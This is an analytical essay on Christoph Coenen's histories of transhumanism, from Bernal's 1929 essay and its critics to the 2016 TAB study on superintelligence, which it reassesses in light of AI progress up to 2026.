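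Next, electrical connections join the brains to one another. When a brain dies after several centuries, the compound mind can replace it and keep its memories, so the members feel immortal. The compound mind can also slow its sense of time until geological change looks like movement. Artificial parts gradually replace the remaining living tissue, and humanity may end as atoms scattered in space that communicate by radiation, "perhaps resolving itself entirely into light".

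Bernal expected most people to find all this repulsive, and admitted that he had felt the distaste himself. He feared that rapid change might anger the majority faster than it strengthened the "mechanists", and that the majority would then end mechanical civilisation. One solution was for the species to split, with one part living a balanced human life and the other "groping unsteadily beyond it". In his early chapter on space, the Earth is a nature reserve, and people travel freely between it and the globes. By the end of the book, the Earth may have become a "human zoo", so well run that its inhabitants do not know they are being observed and experimented on.

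Coenen stresses that the enhanced would secretly control unmodified people. Bell and Taillandier point out that the move into space also protects unmodified people, whom the enhanced might otherwise dominate or exterminate. The two readings are compatible, because in Bernal's scheme the enhanced treat the people they control kindly but do not ask for their consent. Bernal gave the whole scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance of occurring".

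He justified it by calling normal man an evolutionary dead end. In a comment in *New Man*, an online extract from the essay, an editor calls this "balderdash". The editor argues that ordinary people could control the same machines without surgery, and that a brain that evolved with a body would most likely go insane without one.

Coenen finds almost all the core ideas of present-day transhumanism in the essay and in related work from the 1920s and 1930s:

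- electrical links between nerves and machines, and the large-scale conversion of people into cyborgs;
- the growth of embryos outside the body;
- artificial life;
- near-immortality for individual minds within a larger one;
- the settlement of space, with technical details;
- a universe filled with intelligence from Earth.

Haldane and the biologist Julian Huxley, who were friends or close contacts of Bernal, added the ideas of much longer lives and control over the emotions. Coenen names three gaps in these early visions: cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), visions based on the digital revolution and, "arguably", nanofuturism. His hedge about nanofuturism is fair, because Bernal expected chemists to make materials to "a molecular architecture" of their own design, though he described nothing like Drexler's self-copying assemblers.

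The digital gap is large. Bernal's superior minds all grow out of human brains, and Coenen's list does not include a machine that outthinks its makers, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. In a 1968 foreword, Bernal mentioned the electronic computer among the triumphs since 1929, but only as a device for guidance and communications.

### The red scientist and his opponents

In Coenen's third interpretation, these visions helped science gain a place in society. Bernal and Haldane later became famous as "red scientists", and both campaigned for better funding and organisation of research. In Coenen's view, their visions of the future were meant to weaken religion's influence on the elites and to fascinate the public. He sees the essay as part of a fight between left-wing or technocratic progressives and the defenders of Christianity and the old social order. He argues that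 the situation is different when transhumanists provoke religious conservatives today, because scientists and engineers now have high status and some leaders of the computer industry share transhumanist beliefs.

The essay supports the part about science. Bernal compares the scientist of his day to a hunter who lives off the richness of nature, and proposes that research should be more like farming, with hundreds of workers following a plan over many years.

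The evidence for communism in 1929 is weaker. According to Verso Books' *Red Scientist*, Bernal wrote the essay "before and while he was becoming a Marxist". The chapter on the devil takes most of its vocabulary from Sigmund Freud, as Bernal complained in 1968, and mentions the ruling class only in an aside, though socialists have emphasised it and Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism* (2020) treats it as the key to the text. Scientists, not workers, lead his future society. The chapter contains nothing as definite as his statement ten years later, in *The Social Function of Science*, that the full development of science in the service of humanity was incompatible with capitalism. Coenen concedes that Bernal was less fervently technocratic in his more Marxist writings, which suggests that he wrote the essay as a technocrat who was moving towards communism.

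The opponents wrote some of the best-known fiction of the century. Aldous Huxley planned *Brave New World* (1932) as an attack on Wells's utopias and took the idea of ectogenesis from Haldane. The Christian author C. S. Lewis attacked Haldane in his science fiction, and conservative bioethicists still draw on Lewis's essay *The Abolition of Man*. Coenen also counts George Orwell, the Russian novelist Yevgeny Zamyatin and J. R. R. Tolkien among the opponents, and concludes that both dystopian fiction and Christian criticism of technology owe much to the visions they reject.

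The cases are not equally strong. Zamyatin finished his novel *We* around 1921, before *Daedalus*, so he can only have been responding to Wells. Coenen holds that early transhumanist writings deeply influenced Tolkien too, and that *The Lord of the Rings* can in many respects be read as a critique of them. But being able to read a novel this way does not show that its author was responding to those writings. The influence also went the other way, since Bernal was already responding to Aldous Huxley and D. H. Lawrence in 1929.

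### Progress and salvation

Coenen drew on the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg to explain why an irreligious movement sounds so religious. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966), Blumenberg rejected the familiar argument that the belief in progress is Christian hope with God left out. In his account, people first came to believe in progress because of particular successes, mostly in science and technology, and they claimed no more than those successes could support. But Christianity had taught Europeans to expect an answer to the larger question of where history as a whole is going. As the Christian answer lost influence, the question remained, and thinkers stretched the idea of progress to answer it. The idea became a claim about all of history, including the future, and was no longer based on experience.

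Bernal's essay makes a modest claim, that engineers will improve rockets and alloys, and an immense one, that humanity will organise the stars and dissolve into light. Bernal himself described secular hopes replacing religious ones. Now that religion was giving place to science, he wrote, "the paradisical future of the soul fades before the Utopian future of the species".

Coenen therefore calls transhumanism a substitute religion, one that belongs to "a civilisation whose process of enlightenment has stopped halfway through". This claim is hard to test, because almost any large hope can be read as an answer to a religious question. The biographies of Bernal and Haldane offer at least some support for it. Bernal had been an almost fanatical Catholic as a boy, and the historian Mark Adams's work suggests that Haldane's visions served him as a personal religion all his life.

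Coenen finds Gnosticism the religion most similar to transhumanism. The Gnostics of late antiquity believed that a minor and malign god had made the world, and that the body and the Earth imprison what is divine in human beings. Transhumanists also want to escape from the body and the planet, and they regard the world as badly made and think people should deliberately remake it. Coenen says he reads Wells and Bernal with the astonishment and respect that the writer Jorge Luis Borges felt for the Gnostics, but he often finds Kurzweil dull.

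Coenen nevertheless insists that transhumanism is modern. Its followers want results in this world and expect to get them from machines. They also take common Western ideas about science, nature and the body to an extreme. He therefore objects to critics, including some Catholics, who use Gnosticism as a bogeyman.

The comparison with Gnosticism suits Reade, who had contempt for the body, better than it suits Bernal. Bernal wanted his new materials to imitate "the balanced perfection of a living body", likened his globe to a single-celled plant and imagined the Earth returning to a more natural state. A Gnostic would be unlikely to praise the creator's work in this way. Unlike most prophets, Bernal also gave odds and allowed that his opponents might be as right as he was.

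### Influence and other starting points

Much of Coenen's history depends on similarities between texts, which do not prove influence. Some links are well documented, such as Reade's influence on Wells and Haldane's on his friend Bernal. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Bernal, J D*, the novelist Olaf Stapledon acknowledged Bernal's essay in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937), but some later writers used its ideas without knowing of it.

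The evidence is weaker for the later twentieth century. Coenen says that the tradition had largely been forgotten by then, and engineers thinking about death and rockets could have reached similar conclusions on their own. Heil and Coenen admit that speaking of predecessors is problematic, because people develop their ideas under the conditions of their own time. They still see a continuity through Bernal's admirers in science and science fiction, who passed his ideas on more or less indirectly. A new edition of the essay appeared in 1970, just as the technofuturist scene they describe was forming, so direct influence is plausible. Establishing it would require letters, citations or reading lists from that scene.

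Russian cosmism is a harder test of Coenen's interpretations. Critical Posthumanism, an online encyclopedia, follows Coenen on Reade but also discusses Reade's Russian contemporary Nikolai Fedorov, whom some consider the first transhumanist. The cosmists he inspired thought about space travel, immortality and, as Gizmodo notes, bringing the dead back to life. Fedorov was a devout Orthodox Christian. If much the same hopes arose in Moscow without the British Empire or a quarrel with the Church, neither can be a necessary cause. Coenen's second and third interpretations then explain only the British form of transhumanism. His idea of displaced religious needs also has to change, since Fedorov's had not been displaced.

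Other histories start with Julian Huxley, who used the word "transhumanism" in 1951 and popularized it in 1957, though scholars dispute who coined it. Huxley was a liberal who opposed Soviet science, and he thought travel to other planets lay far in the future. A history that starts with him therefore describes a milder doctrine, without Bernal's space habitats or bodiless minds. Coenen counts Huxley among the pioneers, which is reasonable given Huxley's ideas about guiding evolution, though it misrepresents his views on space.

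Transhumanists prefer older ancestors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, wrote that the desire for new capacities is as ancient as the species. At a symposium that Coenen organised in Karlsruhe in July 2013, the sociologist Steve Fuller traced transhumanism to the Renaissance and the Enlightenment. Mali, Coenen and Weinhardt (2013), in *Transhumanism*, report that Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, challenged Fuller and doubted whether anyone should take the transhumanist imagination seriously yet. Against these older origins, Coenen argues that Bacon and the Marquis de Condorcet hoped for longer lives and better minds but did not think of exchanging the body for something superior. This difference seems real to me and justifies starting the history after Darwin.

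### From socialism to the market

Bell and Taillandier also treat Darwin as a precondition, but they begin after the First World War, with Haldane and Bernal. They mention Wells mainly in a note, as an influence on both, and leave out the long imperial prelude. They study transhumanism as political thought about world order and focus on how it changed. Its centre moved from Britain to the United States, computing joined biology as the favoured technology, and liberalism replaced socialism.

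The last of these changes bears on Coenen's boldest claim, that the enhancement debate rests on collectivist ideas despite its talk of individual choice. Collectivism is certainly present in Bernal's work. A newspaper review of December 1929, *The Man of the Future*, remarked that his science ends by abolishing man's "separate individuality". Coenen argues that transhumanism still tells one story about the destiny of the whole species, with technology as the means of salvation for everyone. He thinks that because this story concerns humanity's final destiny, it could serve British imperialism, communism and "digital capitalism" in turn.

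But a shared destiny is a weak form of collectivism. It leaves open who owns the technology and who decides about its use, and the early and late transhumanists disagree on these questions. Haldane and Bernal wanted to abolish capitalism, whereas Max More, who founded the extropian movement in the late 1980s, wanted to keep the market and abolish nearly every other institution. Heil and Coenen had themselves written in 2013 that today's transhumanists, unlike Bernal, mostly favour leaving enhancement to the individual. Coenen's claim better fits Bostrom, who has argued that a single decision-making power at the highest level might one day solve the world's coordination problems.

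In *The earth as our footstool*, Coenen (2015) put more emphasis on change. He called transhumanism an "ideology of extreme progress" whose functions and political context had changed since the early twentieth century, while its images of the future had stayed more or less the same apart from newer technology. The extropians do not fully fit the claim that these images stayed the same, because they kept Bernal's space colonies but hoped to become more individual there, without a shared mind.

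## Superintelligence, the singularity and the technology industry, 2014–2026

In 2014 the newspapers took up the vision that people could build a machine from scratch that would become far more intelligent than they are. Bernal's essay does not contain this vision. Around the same time, the Bundestag's research committee asked TAB to examine how the boundary between people and machines was dissolving. Christoph Kehl and Coenen wrote the resulting study, *Technologien und Visionen der Mensch-Maschine-Entgrenzung* (2016). They analysed the visions in one chapter and the state of the technology in a much longer one, drawing on reports by specialists in neural interfaces, robotics and machine learning for the latter.

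### Artificial humans and altered humans

The chapter on visions separates two traditions, the older of which concerns artificial humans. In the eighteenth century the French engineer Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical flute player, a mechanical duck and an automatic loom that was important for the modern textile industry. Kehl and Coenen connect such machines with philosophers like René Descartes, who explained living bodies as mechanisms. When faith in progress weakened after the French Revolution and early industrialisation, the artificial human became a monster, as in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Slavic word for hard work, to describe a manufactured population of slaves. After the arrival of the computer, AI researchers continued this tradition. Some wanted "strong AI", which Kehl and Coenen define as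 a machine with all aspects of human intelligence, including consciousness, free will and emotions, as opposed to "weak AI", which only solves particular problems.

The second tradition, which includes Bernal and the transhumanists, concerns altering living people. The First World War gave it a practical side. Thousands of maimed men had to return to work, so engineers designed artificial arms with one set of attachments for daily life and another for the factory. In 1960 the scientists Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline introduced the word "cyborg". They argued that adapting an astronaut's body to space made more sense than surrounding the astronaut with an earthly environment.

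The two traditions overlap in mind uploading, which would turn a person into a program, and in people such as Kurzweil, who promotes both. But superintelligence belongs mainly to the older tradition, so the history of transhumanism that Coenen had traced back to Reade and Bernal explains only part of the debate about it.

### From Good's hypothesis to the headlines

The mathematician I. J. Good published the central idea in 1965. If people built a machine that surpassed them in every intellectual activity, including designing machines, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. An "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought that humanity's survival depended on building the first such machine soon, and that it might be the last invention people had to make, provided they could keep it under control.

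The argument does not establish how much each machine improves on the one before. If improvements become harder to find, or have to wait for new chips and slow experiments, the machines' capabilities may level off.

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, described the arrival of superhuman intelligence as a "singularity" and added other routes to it, such as computer networks that merge with their users. Kurzweil made the word popular. Kehl and Coenen found that the debate of the 2010s mostly repeated these writings and added references to newer technology, which in their view had little to do with strong AI.

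They explained the sudden interest by looking at who was taking part. From 1999 the publisher John Brockman held annual dinners, known as the billionaires' dinners, where scientists and transhumanists such as Kurzweil and Bostrom met the heads of companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The industry also paid for research institutes. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and gave money to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. That institute owed its start to the IT entrepreneur James Martin, whose gift to the university was the largest in its history.

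In the spring of 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the cosmologist Max Tegmark published an article in the *Huffington Post* and *The Independent*. They warned that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's greatest mistake, and complained that only a few small institutes were doing serious research on the problem. Tegmark was a founder of one of them, the Future of Life Institute, and the other three were on its scientific advisory board. The *Huffington Post* version appeared in the week cinemas began showing *Transcendence*, a film about an uploaded scientist who tries to take control of the world. Bill Gates and Elon Musk soon issued their own warnings, and widespread press coverage followed.

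Kehl and Coenen concluded that prominent people who warn about strong AI also popularise it, and so draw attention to technology that does not exist. They saw promises of salvation and warnings of catastrophe as two parts of the same marketing. But they said that nobody should ignore the debate just because a small circle had started it.

The observation is correct, but it is a weak objection to the warnings. Anyone who warns early draws attention to something that does not exist yet, and early warning is part of the work of technology assessment. Kehl and Coenen themselves complained that the public debate on autonomous weapons had begun far too late. How early a warning should come depends on how likely the danger is and how long people need to prepare for it.

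### The forecast of 2016

Kehl and Coenen wrote in German that there were no signs of an approaching intelligence explosion. Their English summary, *Technologies and visions of the blurring of boundaries between humans and machines* (2016), called one unlikely "in the foreseeable future". The English claim is slightly stronger, because a lack of signs makes an event unlikely only if the event would show signs in advance.

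Their reasons came from the technical part of the study. AI had succeeded at recognising speech and images, translating texts and playing games, but only through programs specialised for each task. Translation software used statistics and understood neither language. It was largely unclear how to build strong AI. Research in cognitive science also suggested that general intelligence might need a body that interacts with the physical world, and engineers were far from combining perception, planning and manipulation in one robot. Kehl and Coenen expected no commercial breakthrough within twenty years, and probably not for some time after that, for robots that cope with everyday situations. They also warned that growth in computing power did not mean hard scientific problems, such as how the brain works, would soon be solved.

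This agreed with what specialists were telling the office. TAB's *Mensch-Maschine-Entgrenzungen* (2015), an article on the project's first results, noted that roboticists had largely lost interest in classical AI and were turning to machine learning. It also noted that after the Fukushima reactor disaster Japan, probably the leading country in robotics, had no robot that could usefully help.

Kehl and Coenen also reported some evidence on the other side. In March 2016, four months before their study appeared, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo decisively beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. They called this final proof of the potential of machine learning, but game programs were still weak AI by their definition. They wrote that, as long as no new breakthroughs justified visions of strong AI, studying such visions was more like a thought experiment.

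### Ten years later

In July 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, which was a gold-medal score. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and neither was built only for mathematics.

One model can now translate texts, write software and prove theorems, so the premise that AI succeeds only in specialised programs is no longer true. The evidence has also gone against the idea that general intelligence needs a body, at least for intellectual work.

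Some of the other reasons were never relevant to Good's argument. His machine has to design better machines, which requires neither hands nor consciousness. Kehl and Coenen included consciousness and emotions in their definition of strong AI, so a machine could fail to meet it and still improve its successors. Whether any machine is conscious remains undecided. Their forecast about everyday robots runs until 2036, so it is too early to judge it.

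It is also undecided whether an intelligence explosion will follow. A model's success on competition problems does not show how much it can speed up AI research, or whether each generation of models makes a larger improvement possible in the next. The forecast was for the "foreseeable future", which has no end date, so it has not strictly failed, but most of the support for it has gone. By the paper's own condition, the subject is no longer a thought experiment.

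Kehl and Coenen had also worried that talk of superintelligence was distracting people from more urgent questions, such as who should be liable when a learning robot does damage that neither its maker nor its user could foresee. But the question of liability grows more pressing as AI approaches the abilities they considered remote, because the more a machine can do without supervision, the more damage it can do that nobody foresaw.

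### Old visions and interested promoters

Kehl and Coenen repeatedly pointed out that the visions were old and that the people promoting them belonged to overlapping networks. Neither fact shows that a forecast is false. Bernal imagined in 1929 that surgeons would connect nerves to machines, and the technical chapter of the 2016 study describes one such device, the cochlear implant, as standard medicine. Rich promoters can also make a vision more likely to come true. Kehl and Coenen accepted that companies such as Google's parent, Alphabet, were the most likely to realise these visions, but thought this alone did not justify preparing for them.

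Kehl and Coenen's analysis of the networks is more useful for judging testimony. If ten famous people have taken an argument from Good and confirmed one another's opinions at the same meetings, their agreement adds little to the argument. Russell's agreement adds more, because he knew the technology at first hand. Kehl and Coenen cite the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig when they describe the field.

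They based their forecast on a review of the technology, not on the origins of the idea. The weak point was their technical judgement, which many specialists shared. Coenen's 2014 history of transhumanism had set aside whether its visions were plausible, so it offers no evidence for or against superintelligence.

### Companies, capitalism and the military

Coenen's political criticism of the technology industry does not depend on whether the forecast comes true, because a vision can be realized and still serve the interests of a few.

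In his 2014 essay on transhumanism as a challenge for the humanities, Coenen noted that Kurzweil had become a key figure in Google's work on AI. He thought Google's activities in AI, robotics and longevity research gave the impression of an "unequivocally transhumanist agenda". Google's co-founder Larry Page expected people to one day have implants that would supply a fact as soon as they thought about it. Peter Thiel, who made a fortune with PayPal, supported transhumanists financially and in other ways. Intel had titled its 2008 developer conference "Countdown to the Singularity". Coenen concluded that transhumanism had become a substitute religion for significant parts of the "digital upper class". This description seems apt for Kurzweil at least, who wrote that a universe saturated with intelligence would "wake up" and be about as close to God as he could imagine.

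Two years later, Coenen was more cautious. Kehl and Coenen rejected the claim that Google was the spearhead of transhumanism as an unacceptable simplification. They read Page's interview with *Der Spiegel* as expressing a somewhat old-fashioned optimism about progress, which can lead to transhumanism but need not. Page had said that big ideas spread fastest when someone connects them with a product. Kehl and Coenen wrote only that the idea of a substitute religion was not entirely unfounded. This later view fits the evidence better, because most of that evidence consists of public remarks by a few founders and executives. Such remarks do not show why a company buys a robotics firm, and the hope of profit may explain the purchase just as well.

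In 2017 Coenen turned from individual companies to "digital capitalism". He argued that the organised transhumanist movement was small and owed much of its importance to a wider milieu that included leading figures in the technology industry. Critics often saw transhumanism as a radical form of the "Californian ideology", the mixture of counterculture and free-market beliefs associated with Silicon Valley. But left-wing accelerationists, who want to speed up technological change to get beyond capitalism, had similar hopes for technology. Coenen asked whether transhumanism offered a progressive future for the species or was the last ideology left to liberal capitalism in its competition with nationalism and religion. He wanted people to judge each version of transhumanism by the kind of society it would serve, which is a better test than whether its supporters praise individual choice.

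In *Transcending Natural Limitations*, Coenen (2021) extended the argument to the military–industrial complex, the alliance of armed forces and arms manufacturers. He described transhumanists and the military as each tempted by what the other offers. Transhumanism offers the military the prospect of greater power, especially by linking people with computers, and a story that makes weapons research look liberating. Military programmes, in turn, can develop technology that so far has little civilian use. One example, which Coenen and Kehl had discussed in 2016, is the NBIC initiative's prediction that soldiers in the 2040s would control vehicles and weapons by thought alone.

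This claim is about mutual advantage, which is easier to support than a claim about belief. A defence official can fund an interface between brain and weapon without sharing the transhumanist wish to live for ever. Coenen also suggested that present-day transhumanism arose where military research, the new IT industry and the counterculture of the 1970s met. This traces the American movement to closer sources than Bernal and fills part of the gap left by Coenen's British history.

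### Visions as practices

To support arguments like these, an analyst has to study both the claims in a vision and how people use it. Later projects at ITAS shifted the emphasis of vision assessment towards what people do with visions. ITAS lists one project on guiding images and visions as "socio-epistemic practices" (roughly, things people do together that produce and organise knowledge) and another that applies the same term to "socio-technical futures".

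Kehl and Coenen took this approach because nobody can reliably predict how people will use an emerging technology, so research on its future has to begin with present practices, hopes and fears. Visions express these and also have effects of their own. Kehl and Coenen cited acatech, the German academy of engineering, which had argued in 2012 that ideas about the future justify public funding programmes and influence engineers' decisions.

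In December 2015, for example, Musk, who had been warning about superintelligence, announced that he and others would fund OpenAI, a new organisation that would do AI research and publish the results. Kehl and Coenen mention the suspicion that he was using the warnings as cover for competing with Google. An analyst who studies practices can leave the question of his motives open and look at how people used the vision of superintelligence to raise money, recruit researchers and found a laboratory. By 2026 OpenAI was one of the world's leading developers of AI, so the fear of superintelligence had probably helped to bring it closer.

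A parliament also needs to know whether to prepare for the event a vision describes, and it cannot learn that from a study of the vision's present effects. Kehl and Coenen therefore called for comparing visions with the state of the technology as well as examining how futurist debates develop.

### The lectures of 2025

Coenen returned to superintelligence and its promoters in several lectures in 2025. ITAS gives their titles, dates and places:

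- "Two imaginative paths to non-human superintelligence, and their convergence and current relevance", at the Shanghai Forum on 26 April;
- "TESCREAL, Religion and the Question of Gnosticism", at Hong Kong Baptist University on 6 May;
- "Zur neueren Ideologieproduktion transhumanistisch gesinnter Oligarchen" (on the recent production of ideology by oligarchs with transhumanist sympathies), in a Karlsruhe lecture series on 26 November;
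- "The Socialist Roots of Transhumanism and Their Relevance for the Singularity Concept", at East China Normal University in Shanghai on 28 November.

TESCREAL is an acronym that critics use for transhumanism and six related movements: extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The title does not show whether Coenen accepts the grouping, and the Karlsruhe title does not name the oligarchs.

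He seems to have published little on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. None of the titles ITAS lists for him from 2018 to 2026 mentions it. The closest are lectures such as "More Horrible than Demogorgon? Intelligent Machines and Human Destiny" (2020) and one on the ethics of AI in technology assessment (Hefei, April 2025).
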